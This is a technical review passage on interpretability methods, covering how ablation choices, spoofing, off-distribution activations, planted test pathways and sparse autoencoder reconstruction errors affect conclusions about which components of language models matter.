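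A fixed test makes methods comparable, but a method that ranks first with these counterfactual prompts might not rank first with zeros or means. The field also has no shared standard. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) grades circuits by mean-ablating everything outside them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does the same, but acknowledges that resampling from the model's pretraining data is a much harder test to pass.

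Researchers who score the same components under several ablations get mixed results. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies heads that help a model give the ordinary sum plus one. The model gave the ordinary sum every time these heads were ablated, whether with zeros, means or activations chosen for each problem. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares counterfactual inputs for a protein model that detects repeated sequences. The choice of input changed the size of the circuits more than the mechanism, and all the circuits shared a common core.

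Faithfulness alone can also be misleading under zero ablation. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), keeping only a comparison set of heads in a Llama model and zeroing the rest preserved more accuracy on several languages than keeping only the proposed circuit. But removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The researchers suggest that zeroing the other heads may have helped by removing interference.

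The largest recent changes in score come from small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds and evaluates circuits with counterfactual ablation, then re-evaluates some of them with mean ablation. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of two docstring circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, fell to 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well under a different ablation generally kept most of the network's edges, which left few to ablate.

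## What happens when an ablation puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own?

Even a single ablation can give later layers a combination of inputs that no sentence would produce, and testing a small circuit can mean overwriting more than a hundred attention heads at once. If the output gets worse, the network may have lost information it needed, or the unfamiliar state may have disrupted its later computations. Deleting pixels from an image creates the same ambiguity. Hooker and colleagues tried to resolve it by retraining the network, but retraining changes the components the researcher wants to explain.

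### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can make a model perform worse: deletion, which removes information about the input that later layers would have used, and spoofing, which inserts false information. A spoofed model may treat the input as a different one, as when head 9.9's activation is replaced with one from a prompt about Alice and the head promotes "Alice". The false information may also conflict with the output of other components. Later activations can then become incoherent in ways the model was not trained to handle.

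Only deletion measures a component's importance, because only deletion reflects what the component contributed. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. It gives the first label probability 1 on x and the second label probability 1 on x′. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original output would be log 2, or about 0.69. Running the model on x with the activation from x′ removes the same information about x, but the model then gives the wrong label probability 1 and the divergence is infinite.

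Spoofing can occur in a state the network reaches on its own. In this example, the inserted activation puts the classifier in exactly the state it normally reaches on x′. Changing one neuron alone nearly always creates a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but this does no harm and involves no spoofing if later layers treat the old and new values alike.

Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond that of the best constant replacement to spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers false information. By this reasoning, spoofing accounts for at least 94% of the average loss gap under zero ablation and at least 91% under mean ablation for the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. These are lower bounds because even the best constant may cause some spoofing.

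### How far a replacement pushes

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a way to calculate how strongly a replacement value spoofs. It uses pairs of matched prompts with opposite answers. In the simplest case, the component outputs one number on each prompt, and the midpoint between the two numbers favours neither answer. The position of a replacement r, relative to this midpoint, is

λ = (r − midpoint) / (original value − midpoint)

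The component has its original value at λ = 1, a neutral replacement at λ = 0, and its value on the other prompt at λ = −1.

Suppose a component outputs 5 on one prompt and 3 on the other, so the midpoint is 4. On the first prompt, zero ablation gives λ = (0 − 4)/(5 − 4) = −4. The replacement is four times as far from the midpoint, towards the wrong answer, as the other prompt's value. On the second prompt, zero ablation gives λ = (0 − 4)/(3 − 4) = 4, which pushes towards the right answer. Zero ablation can therefore make the component look essential on the first prompt and harmful on the second, even though it helps equally on both.

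Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint is zero, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that this is rare for components specialised for a task. Mean ablation is neutral if the reference set's average equals the midpoint, which is plausible when the set contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. Resampling from general text gives the component's average over that text plus random variation. If that average is close to zero, resampling amounts to zero ablation plus noise.

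The formula gives only the position of the replacement. The paper assumes that the output responds linearly to λ within the natural range, but at λ = −4 the effect could be larger or smaller than four times the effect at −1.

### Gaussian noise compared with ordinary text

Zhang and Nanda tested whether unnatural states change which components look important. They ran denoising experiments with two methods of corruption. One added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. The other replaced those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", so the corrupted prompt was still ordinary text.

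For factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored several neighbouring MLP layers together at the subject's last token. The layers around layer 16 stood out clearly under noise but barely under token replacement. The peak was two to five times as high under noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. Meng and colleagues had previously used noise to argue that models recall facts in their early-middle MLP layers, so this evidence depends partly on the method of corruption.

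Noise can exaggerate the peak, but when GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times as concentrated under token replacement as under noise. The two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, token replacement and noise identified largely different heads. With logit difference as the metric, token replacement found five heads and noise found eight, with three in common. The token replacement heads agreed better with earlier research, but some agreement was to be expected because the earlier researchers had corrupted their prompts in the same way.

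On the IOI task, the result depended on the metric. With logit difference, noise identified the same seven heads as token replacement, plus one more. With probability or KL divergence, noise also identified head 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps the model notice the repeated name. Head 0.10 normally attends from the second occurrence of the name to the first, but this attention largely disappeared under noise, probably because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly.

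Zhang and Nanda then examined the Name Mover Heads, which normally give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement preserved this pattern but switched the two names' roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The researchers interpret this as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism. But deleting the information about which name to avoid could also produce a nearly even split.

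A follow-up experiment is better evidence of disruption. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of the heads that steer the Name Movers away from the wrong name. This fully restored the logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04, where 1 is the clean run), but the score after noise was only 0.49. If the missing signal had been the only problem, restoring it should have worked in both cases. They call their evidence tentative but extend the warning to ablations that give internal layers unfamiliar inputs.

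Token replacement also spoofs, because it gives the model false information about which name was repeated. Its advantage is that this information is consistent, so the model can process it as usual.

### Unnatural combinations of natural activations

Using only activations from real text doesn't guarantee a natural state either. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a simple geometric example. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural activations fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The points c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc, so both are natural. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the second gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

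√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

The new point is outside the disc, even though both of its coordinates come from natural activations. The opposite swap gives c, which is natural, so some patches stay inside the disc.

They also prove a general version. Suppose that swapping coordinates between natural activations never produces an unnatural one. Then changing one coordinate at a time, to any value it takes on some input, could produce every combination of those values, and all of them would be natural. The coordinates could therefore vary independently. If the natural activations form a convex shape (one with no holes or dents), that shape must be a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Neurons in a real layer are closely related, so patching some of them will eventually produce an unnatural combination.

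Grant and colleagues then measured three kinds of intervention in language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- SAE reconstruction also raises the model's loss. They tested it on 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in an activation carry a particular variable, then swaps only that part between two runs. They tested 1,000 activations from an earlier study's model.

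They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. In all three cases, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations, even when the interventions had the intended effect on the model's answers. They did not measure zero or mean ablation.

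### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A departure from the natural distribution, which Grant and colleagues call divergence, doesn't by itself make a conclusion wrong. They call it harmless if later computation ignores it. For example, if the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the layer's result is unchanged.

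Nonlinear layers can also produce the same output from different inputs. Suppose two values, a and b, always rise and fall together, so that natural inputs produce pairs such as (1, 1) and (5, 5). Patching b from the first pair into the second gives (5, 1), which never occurs naturally. If later layers use only the sign of b, the output is still the same as for (5, 5) because b is still positive.

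Divergence is pernicious if it produces a result through computation that natural inputs don't use. Their example is a small network that reads four numbers and has three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and answers "class A" if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural activations. A researcher tries to turn class B into class A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

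| Activation | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

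Both patches make the network output "A", but in the first case the output comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Judging by the output alone, the researcher would wrongly conclude that this patch had used the network's normal way of recognising class A.

The last row, computed from the same weights, shows a risk of mean ablation. The network answers "A" for every natural class A activation but not for their average. In a nonlinear network, averaging can remove even what the reference inputs have in common.

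A patch can also seem safe in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context-dependent value to the network. With the first patched activation, the network still outputs "A" when this value is below 0.75, but it outputs the third class when the value is above 0.75. On natural inputs, the value would have to exceed 1 for the network to output the third class.

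Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim the researcher is making. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which would mislead a researcher studying that layer. Grant and colleagues did not find a general method for distinguishing harmful from harmless divergence.

### Planting hidden pathways

Testing such a method requires knowing which interventions work for the wrong reason. For this purpose, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway contains units that become active only if a later layer's input goes further in some direction than it does on any benchmark prompt. The pathways are therefore inactive on these prompts and leave the model's answers unchanged. An intervention that moves a later layer's input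 outside its usual range can activate them, and they then push the model towards one answer or another.

The models had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" or the right pronoun after "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeded if it made the model give the answer for a matched prompt. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches of the residual stream at one token, mean-difference patching and DAS. They then switched off the planted pathway. If a successful answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

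The obvious way to detect such cases is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen measured its distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through its nearest neighbours (local PCA). They also tested downstream effects by restricting every later MLP neuron, at the last token, to the range it takes in natural runs that give the same answer, and measuring how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

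The table shows how well each method separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The scores are AUROC values, where 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 means the method tends to pick the wrong ones. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

| Method | Pathway visible in single units | Every unit in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
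| Restricting later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later activations onto nearby natural ones, then restricting | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, the two distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activations can switch the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Distance was more useful when they included failed interventions and tested whether a pathway supplied most of the preference for the answer. Local PCA then scored between 0.53 and 0.84. A large distance can therefore indicate a disturbed network, but it doesn't show which successful experiments to distrust.

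The scores in the middle column are high partly by construction, because restricting neurons to their natural range nearly switches off a pathway whose units are normally silent. The last column is the harder test because each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Projection helped on several models and tasks, but for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B no method was reliably better than chance.

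*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. The library flags patched activations that are far from natural ones by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It then labels the divergence harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if the effect is large. In Liu and Chen's tests, this distance scored anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82 on successful interventions. A large effect isn't good evidence of a hidden pathway either, since a patch that correctly targets the model's own mechanism should also have a large effect.

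Searching for an intervention makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the three kinds that are visible in single units. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mostly from those pathways. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal is strong, at most about 7% did. DAS is trained only to find a direction that gives the desired answer, so it will use a planted pathway when that is easier than using the real mechanism.

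### Ordinary models

Planted pathways show what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does, so Liu and Chen ran the downstream test on the original models. They counted an intervention as suspicious if restricting later neurons removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. Among successful interventions using full patches, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% were suspicious in any model and task.

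Another version of DAS could not use the direction DAS had found earlier or the activation's main direction of variation, which made success through the usual mechanism harder. In Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement (about 32%) were suspicious. With a stricter version that excluded four main directions, 47 of 155 were. All of these suspicious successes came from interventions on the last token at layer 20, where full patches produced none.

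Liu and Chen describe the Qwen cases only as candidates, because without planted pathways they can't confirm that the mechanism is wrong. The low rates elsewhere don't rule out wrong mechanisms. On planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that were visible in single units, but at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed in its normal range. Ordinary patches could therefore still rely on unusual combinations of individually normal activations without being detected.

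### What can be inferred for ablation

These experiments test patches and learned interventions, not zero ablation. The closest match is the full patch, which is counterfactual ablation of the residual stream at one token. None of the successful full patches in the unmodified models was suspicious, which is reassuring for that method but less so for ablating a single head, because the replacement must then combine with the original activations of all the other heads. Zero ablation may also push an activation much further than a matched prompt does, as the λ = −4 example shows.

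A patch succeeds only if the model gives one particular answer, but an ablation makes a component look important whenever the output gets worse. Accidentally damaging an answer should be easier than accidentally producing the right one, so the rate at which patches succeed through the wrong mechanism may underestimate the problem for ablation.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives another reason for caution by proving that, even in a simplified model, patching a component and removing its contribution from the weights give results that depend on different quantities. Neither result limits the other. Redundancy between components causes this difference and also makes noising and denoising disagree.

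An example from Grant and colleagues shows how an ordinary ablation can create an effect that the intact network never has. The output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. On the activation (1, 1, 1, 1), y is 1. Replacing h₂ with zero raises y to 2. Replacing it with 3, its value on another input, lowers y to −1 and reverses the decision. Both results show correctly that h₂ offsets h₁, but neither shows that the pair influences the network's natural decisions. Exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in real networks, as the researchers acknowledge, though partial cancellation would cause a smaller version of the same error.

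An off-distribution activation is not enough reason to reject an ablation result. Almost any internal intervention puts the network in an unnatural state, many of the resulting differences don't affect later layers, and the ordinary patches in these four models rarely depended on neurons outside their usual range.

This is consistent with the large share of measured importance that Li and Janson attribute to spoofing, because false information can do a lot of damage while every neuron stays within its normal range, as when a head passes on the wrong name. A researcher could partly separate the two problems by repeating an ablation with later neurons restricted to their natural ranges. If most of the damage disappeared, abnormal activity probably caused it. If the damage remained, the cause could be deletion, a plausible but false signal, or an unusual combination of normal values. Liu and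 Chen did not try this with ablations, and they warn that later layers may compensate for the restriction.

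## Why does the loss rise when sparse autoencoder reconstructions are spliced in, and compared with what?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to reproduce activations closely, so the reconstructions should disturb a model far less than zeros, averages or another prompt's activations do. Language models still predict text worse when reconstructions replace their activations. The damage looks more or less serious depending on the comparison, and researchers have used several.

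### Reconstruction and error

In symbols, an SAE with latent values z₁, z₂ and so on, and decoder directions d₁, d₂ and so on, reconstructs an activation x as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the decoder bias. Whatever the reconstruction misses is the error:

x = x̂ + error

Splicing replaces x with x̂ at every token position, which deletes the reconstruction error. If the latents held everything that later layers use, this would change nothing. A rise in loss means that the error carried useful information, that later layers process the activation incorrectly without it, or both.

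### Loss recovered

Many papers report the damage as loss recovered. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − intact loss) / (zero-ablated loss − intact loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs the zero vector scores 0%. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 3 with the reconstruction spliced in, and 13 with zero ablation. The score is then 1 − 1/11, or about 91%.

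Now suppose that mean ablation at the same place gives a loss of 7 (an invented figure). Measured against this baseline, the same SAE scores 1 − 1/5, or 80%, although neither the SAE nor the model has changed.

Zero ablation also gives an SAE credit for output that conveys nothing about the input. An SAE with no active latents outputs only its decoder bias, which would ideally equal the average activation. Its spliced loss would then be 7, and it would score 1 − 5/11, or 55%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise this problem themselves, calling zero "arguably too poor a baseline" and the mean better justified.

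Their figures show how much the reference varies from place to place:

| Model and layer | Intact loss | MLP output zeroed | Attention output zeroed | Residual stream zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 13 | 2.54 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 30.36 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 27 | 2.54 | 26.11 | 3.08 | 12.45 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 11.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 20 | 1.97 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 10.46 |

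Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 12.45. Zeroing the residual stream after the last layer, layer 27, gives exactly this loss. Zeroing it at layer 13 gives 30.36, which is far worse than a uniform guess, because the later layers turn the zeros into confident wrong predictions. A score that uses 30.36 as its baseline mostly shows that the model does better with the SAE spliced in than when it is badly malfunctioning.

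The reference also makes scores from different parts of a model hard to compare. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), another version of the same paper, lists two SAEs for MLP outputs in Pythia-2.8B, each with 51 active latents on average. The SAE at layer 16 raised the loss by 0.0079 and scored 80%, while the one at layer 20 raised it by 0.0076 and scored 94%. The scores differ because zeroing the MLP output raises the loss by only 0.04 at layer 16 but by 0.13 at layer 20. A rise of 0.0079 would have scored 99.9% in the residual stream at layer 16.

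### Zero, mean, raw loss or training compute

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used zero ablation because Bricken and colleagues had defined the measure that way in 2023. They argue that a different reference would not change their conclusions. For one model and one site, every SAE is scored against the same intact loss and the same ablated loss, so changing the reference rescales every SAE's shortfall from 100% by the same factor. If a second SAE in the example had a spliced loss of 2.5, it would score 95% with the zero reference and 90% with the mean. With either reference, it beats the first SAE and has half the shortfall.

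This defence works for their purpose, which was to compare two kinds of SAE at the same site. It doesn't help a reader judge from a single score of 95% whether an SAE is any good. Rankings of heads are also less safe, because each head has its own replacement value and changing the ablation method can raise one head's score while lowering another's.

Mean ablation can also fail as a baseline. At one attention site in the last layer of Gemma-7B, SAEs scored above 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the text they used differed from the model's training data, and that mean ablation at this site lowered the loss, so the formula would divide by a negative number if the mean were the reference.

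They suggest that the plain rise in loss may be more informative, and they used it in later work. It needs no ablation and can be compared between sites in one model. Comparing models is harder, because a rise of 0.1 undoes more of a strong model's learning than of a weak model's.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) proposes judging a spliced model in absolute terms, by the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. Splicing an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same splice scored 98.2% on loss recovered, with zero ablation as the baseline.

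The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, cutting compute to a tenth would raise the loss by only 12%. Zeroing the residual stream can make the loss several times larger, so the SAE's damage looks tiny by comparison.

The compute measure gives a better sense of scale, but it requires the losses of several smaller models trained in the same way, and the result depends on the curve fitted through them. A 90% drop in equivalent compute also doesn't mean that 90% of the model's mechanisms are missing, because GPT-4 with reconstructions spliced in can have the same average loss as a smaller model but fail on different text.

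Scores computed without running the rest of the model also use a reference. Variance explained compares the squared reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation. A personal research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, reports that an SAE in Pythia-410M explained 96% of the variance but raised the loss by 76.5% when spliced in. An SAE in the smaller Pythia-70M explained only 81% but raised the loss less, by 66%. The squared error was almost four times as large in the larger model, but the activations varied about 18 times as much, so dividing by the variance made the reconstruction look better.

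Those SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens. In a later check on SAEs with 32 active latents, ten times as much training cut the rise in the larger model from 29% to 8%, and the larger model then did better than the smaller one. The log is therefore poor evidence about what SAEs can achieve, but the arithmetic of variance explained applies to any SAE.

### Errors of the same size

The damage can also be compared with the damage from other errors of the same length. Wes Gurnee made this comparison in GPT-2 small, and Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later repeated it in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. For each activation x, Gurnee picked a random point as far from x as the reconstruction was. He then ran the model from the reconstruction and from the random point, and compared their KL divergences from the original predictions.

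In the residual stream, reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The gap in the residual stream remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of just one token, so errors accumulating across the text can't explain it. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to lie in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive.

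Lee and Heimersheim suspected the random points. Gurnee had drawn them with no preference for any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A step in an arbitrary direction may mostly change things that later layers ignore. They replaced it with a step along

d = x₁ − x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are two activations unrelated to x. In one version both came from real text, and in the other both came from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

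The direction between two unrelated activations, x₁ − x₂, corrects an earlier attempt at a realistic direction, which pointed from the original activation x towards another activation x₁. A step along x₁ − x removes part of x as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim found that such steps changed the output more than steps of the same length along x₁ − x₂.

The new directions generally gave a KL divergence much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6 the two nearly matched for SAEs with various numbers of active latents. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that the errors no longer look pathological, although they report considerable variation between layers.

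Whether the errors were pathological therefore depended on what counted as an ordinary error, much as the importance of a pixel depends on what counts as an absent one. The errors are still harmful under the new comparison. A reconstruction error does roughly as much damage as an equally long step between unrelated activations, even though a reconstruction should preserve the original's content. A large effect could even be a good sign for the latents, because leaving out a genuine feature changes a direction that later layers use, while random noise is almost at right angles to any such direction.

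Comparing errors at equal distance also isn't neutral, because how SAE errors compare with other errors can depend on the distance chosen. End-to-end SAEs, trained to preserve the model's final predictions, often have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along these SAEs' error directions, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose sharply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

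### What the error contains

Grant and colleagues measured how far reconstructions lie from natural activations, but the distance doesn't reveal what is missing. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the best linear map W from the activation to the error:

error = Wx + remainder

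The linear part, Wx, accounted for about half of the error (15% to 72% across SAEs), whereas x would not predict random noise. The error's squared length was even more predictable, and larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens. Shrinkage, the tendency of some SAEs to make latent values too small, does not fully explain this. Shrinkage alone would make Wx point in nearly the same direction as x, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

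In the middle layers, the remainder stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew with the number of active latents fixed. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part includes features that a larger SAE could still learn, while the remainder mostly doesn't. As evidence, they report that SAEs trained on the remainder reconstructed their target less well than SAEs trained on the linear part did, and that their latents were slightly harder to interpret. Using a slower search instead of the encoder to choose the latents left the remainder almost unchanged.

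They then measured how much each part matters to the model by adding one part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B. This time 0% was the loss of the ordinary spliced model and 100% the loss of the intact one, so the result didn't depend on zero ablation. Adding back either part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. Both parts therefore contribute to the rise, and if the trend holds, larger SAEs with the same number of active latents will remove only one of them.

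### Activations built from latents

If activations are simply sums of latents, we should be able to build a realistic activation by adding latents together. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this near the start of GPT-2 small. They moved a real activation towards a target in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest, using 1,000 starting points for each kind of target.

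| Target | Average step | Difference from real targets (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Random point with realistic mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |
| Latents swapped for equally rare ones | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Latents swapped, with realistic angles between them | 43.5 | 0.11 |

Giglemiani and colleagues found that swapping latents for equally rare ones was not enough to imitate a real activation, but preserving the angles between latents came close. They conclude that activations are not just a "bag of SAE latents", since the relations between latents matter too.

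This result is partly due to distance, because targets without realistic angles lay farther from the starting point. When the researchers made each step a fixed percentage of the way to the target, the differences were 0.27 without realistic angles and 0.22 with them. Latents picked entirely at random gave a difference of 0.19, slightly better than both.

A second test supports the conclusion more clearly. Real activations usually sit on a plateau, where a small change hardly affects the final layer. Synthetic activations had less of a plateau, and even those with realistic angles resembled random points. Giglemiani and colleagues report that reconstruction error explains little of this difference. They studied only one layer and short prompts, but the result suggests that a model can respond differently to an unusual mixture of latents than to a real activation, even when each latent occurs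 in real activations.

### Setting a latent to zero

Ablating a single latent also creates a new mixture, but choosing a replacement value is easier than for an attention head because a typical latent is already zero on most tokens.

Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens, with an average value of 5 when active, so its mean over all tokens is 0.05. On a token where it equals 5, zero ablation removes 5 units and mean ablation removes 4.95. Resampling from other tokens inserts a zero 99 times out of 100 and also removes 4.95 on average. The three methods give nearly the same result, unlike in the Gemma-2-2B case, where a head looked essential under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation.

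Some latents are dense, meaning they are active on a large share of tokens. If a latent is active on 90% of tokens and averages 10 when active, its mean over all tokens is 9. On a token where it equals 10, zero ablation lowers it by 10 and mean ablation by only 1. Zero is an unusual value for such a latent, and most of what zero ablation removes is a constant that later layers may rely on, as with an attention head.

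Gao and colleagues found that latents become dense when the number active at once approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models that were trained with a penalty that prevented latents from being active very often. With other SAEs, a researcher can check how often a latent is active before treating zero as its natural value.

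Setting a latent to zero is not a neutral change to the activation, even if the latent is sparse. Giglemiani and colleagues cite an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which ablating latents affected the model much more than doubling them. For a latent with value z and direction d, ablation adds −zd to the activation and doubling adds +zd. Both changes have the same length, so distance from the original activation can't explain why ablation had the larger effect. The model's output may depend mainly on whether a feature is present, which ablation changes and doubling does not.

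### Keeping or dropping the error

The researcher also has to decide what to do with the error. There are two ways to zero latent i:

error kept: x − zᵢdᵢ

error dropped: x̂ − zᵢdᵢ

An ablation can subtract a latent's contribution from either the original activation or the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. In the second case, splicing in the reconstruction has already raised the loss before the latent is ablated.

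Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, s − 5), where s is the sum of 3 from the latent, 2 from all other latents combined and 2 from the error.

| | Output with the latent | Output without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept | 7 − 5 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Error dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The latent is essential when the error is kept, but removing the latent changes nothing when the error is dropped, because the neuron is already inactive. A researcher who dropped the error but compared the result with the intact model would report an effect of 2 and wrongly attribute it to the latent.

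Keeping the reconstruction error is usually better for measuring what one latent does in the original model, but it can still underestimate the effect. If shrinkage makes the SAE encode a feature's value as 3 when it is really 3.5, zeroing the latent leaves 0.5 of the feature in the error.

When researchers build a circuit from latents, they include the reconstruction error as an extra component, called the error node. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) notes that this node is often among the most important components, so part of the explanation is a vector that nobody has interpreted. But removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

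The same choice arises with transcoders. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains that a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output from a few active latents, so it replaces the layer's computation and not just one activation. The survey describes replacement models that use transcoders for the MLP layers and add error nodes. On a given prompt, such a model reproduces the original output exactly because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss, so the match is not evidence that the transcoders are accurate. Karvonen reports that without such corrections, replacement models gave the original model's output in only about half of cases, even for fairly simple behaviours.

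### One layer and many layers

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) measured how splicing in one SAE affected benchmark scores as well as loss. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The last column shows results after they finetuned the model to work with the SAE.

| Model | Intact | SAE spliced in | SAE spliced in, model finetuned |
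|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

MMLU scores should also be compared with chance, which is 25% because each question has four options. The smallest model lost 5.1 of its 24.3 points above chance, about a fifth, and the largest lost less than 3% of its points above chance. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the largest model lost 4.3 points, more than the 9-billion-parameter model did, so it isn't more robust in general.

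Errors grow quickly when researchers splice in several SAEs at once, as they would to trace a circuit of latents without error nodes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 3.55 with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven. With five SAEs at a different set of layers, it was almost 10, which Chen and colleagues describe as worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

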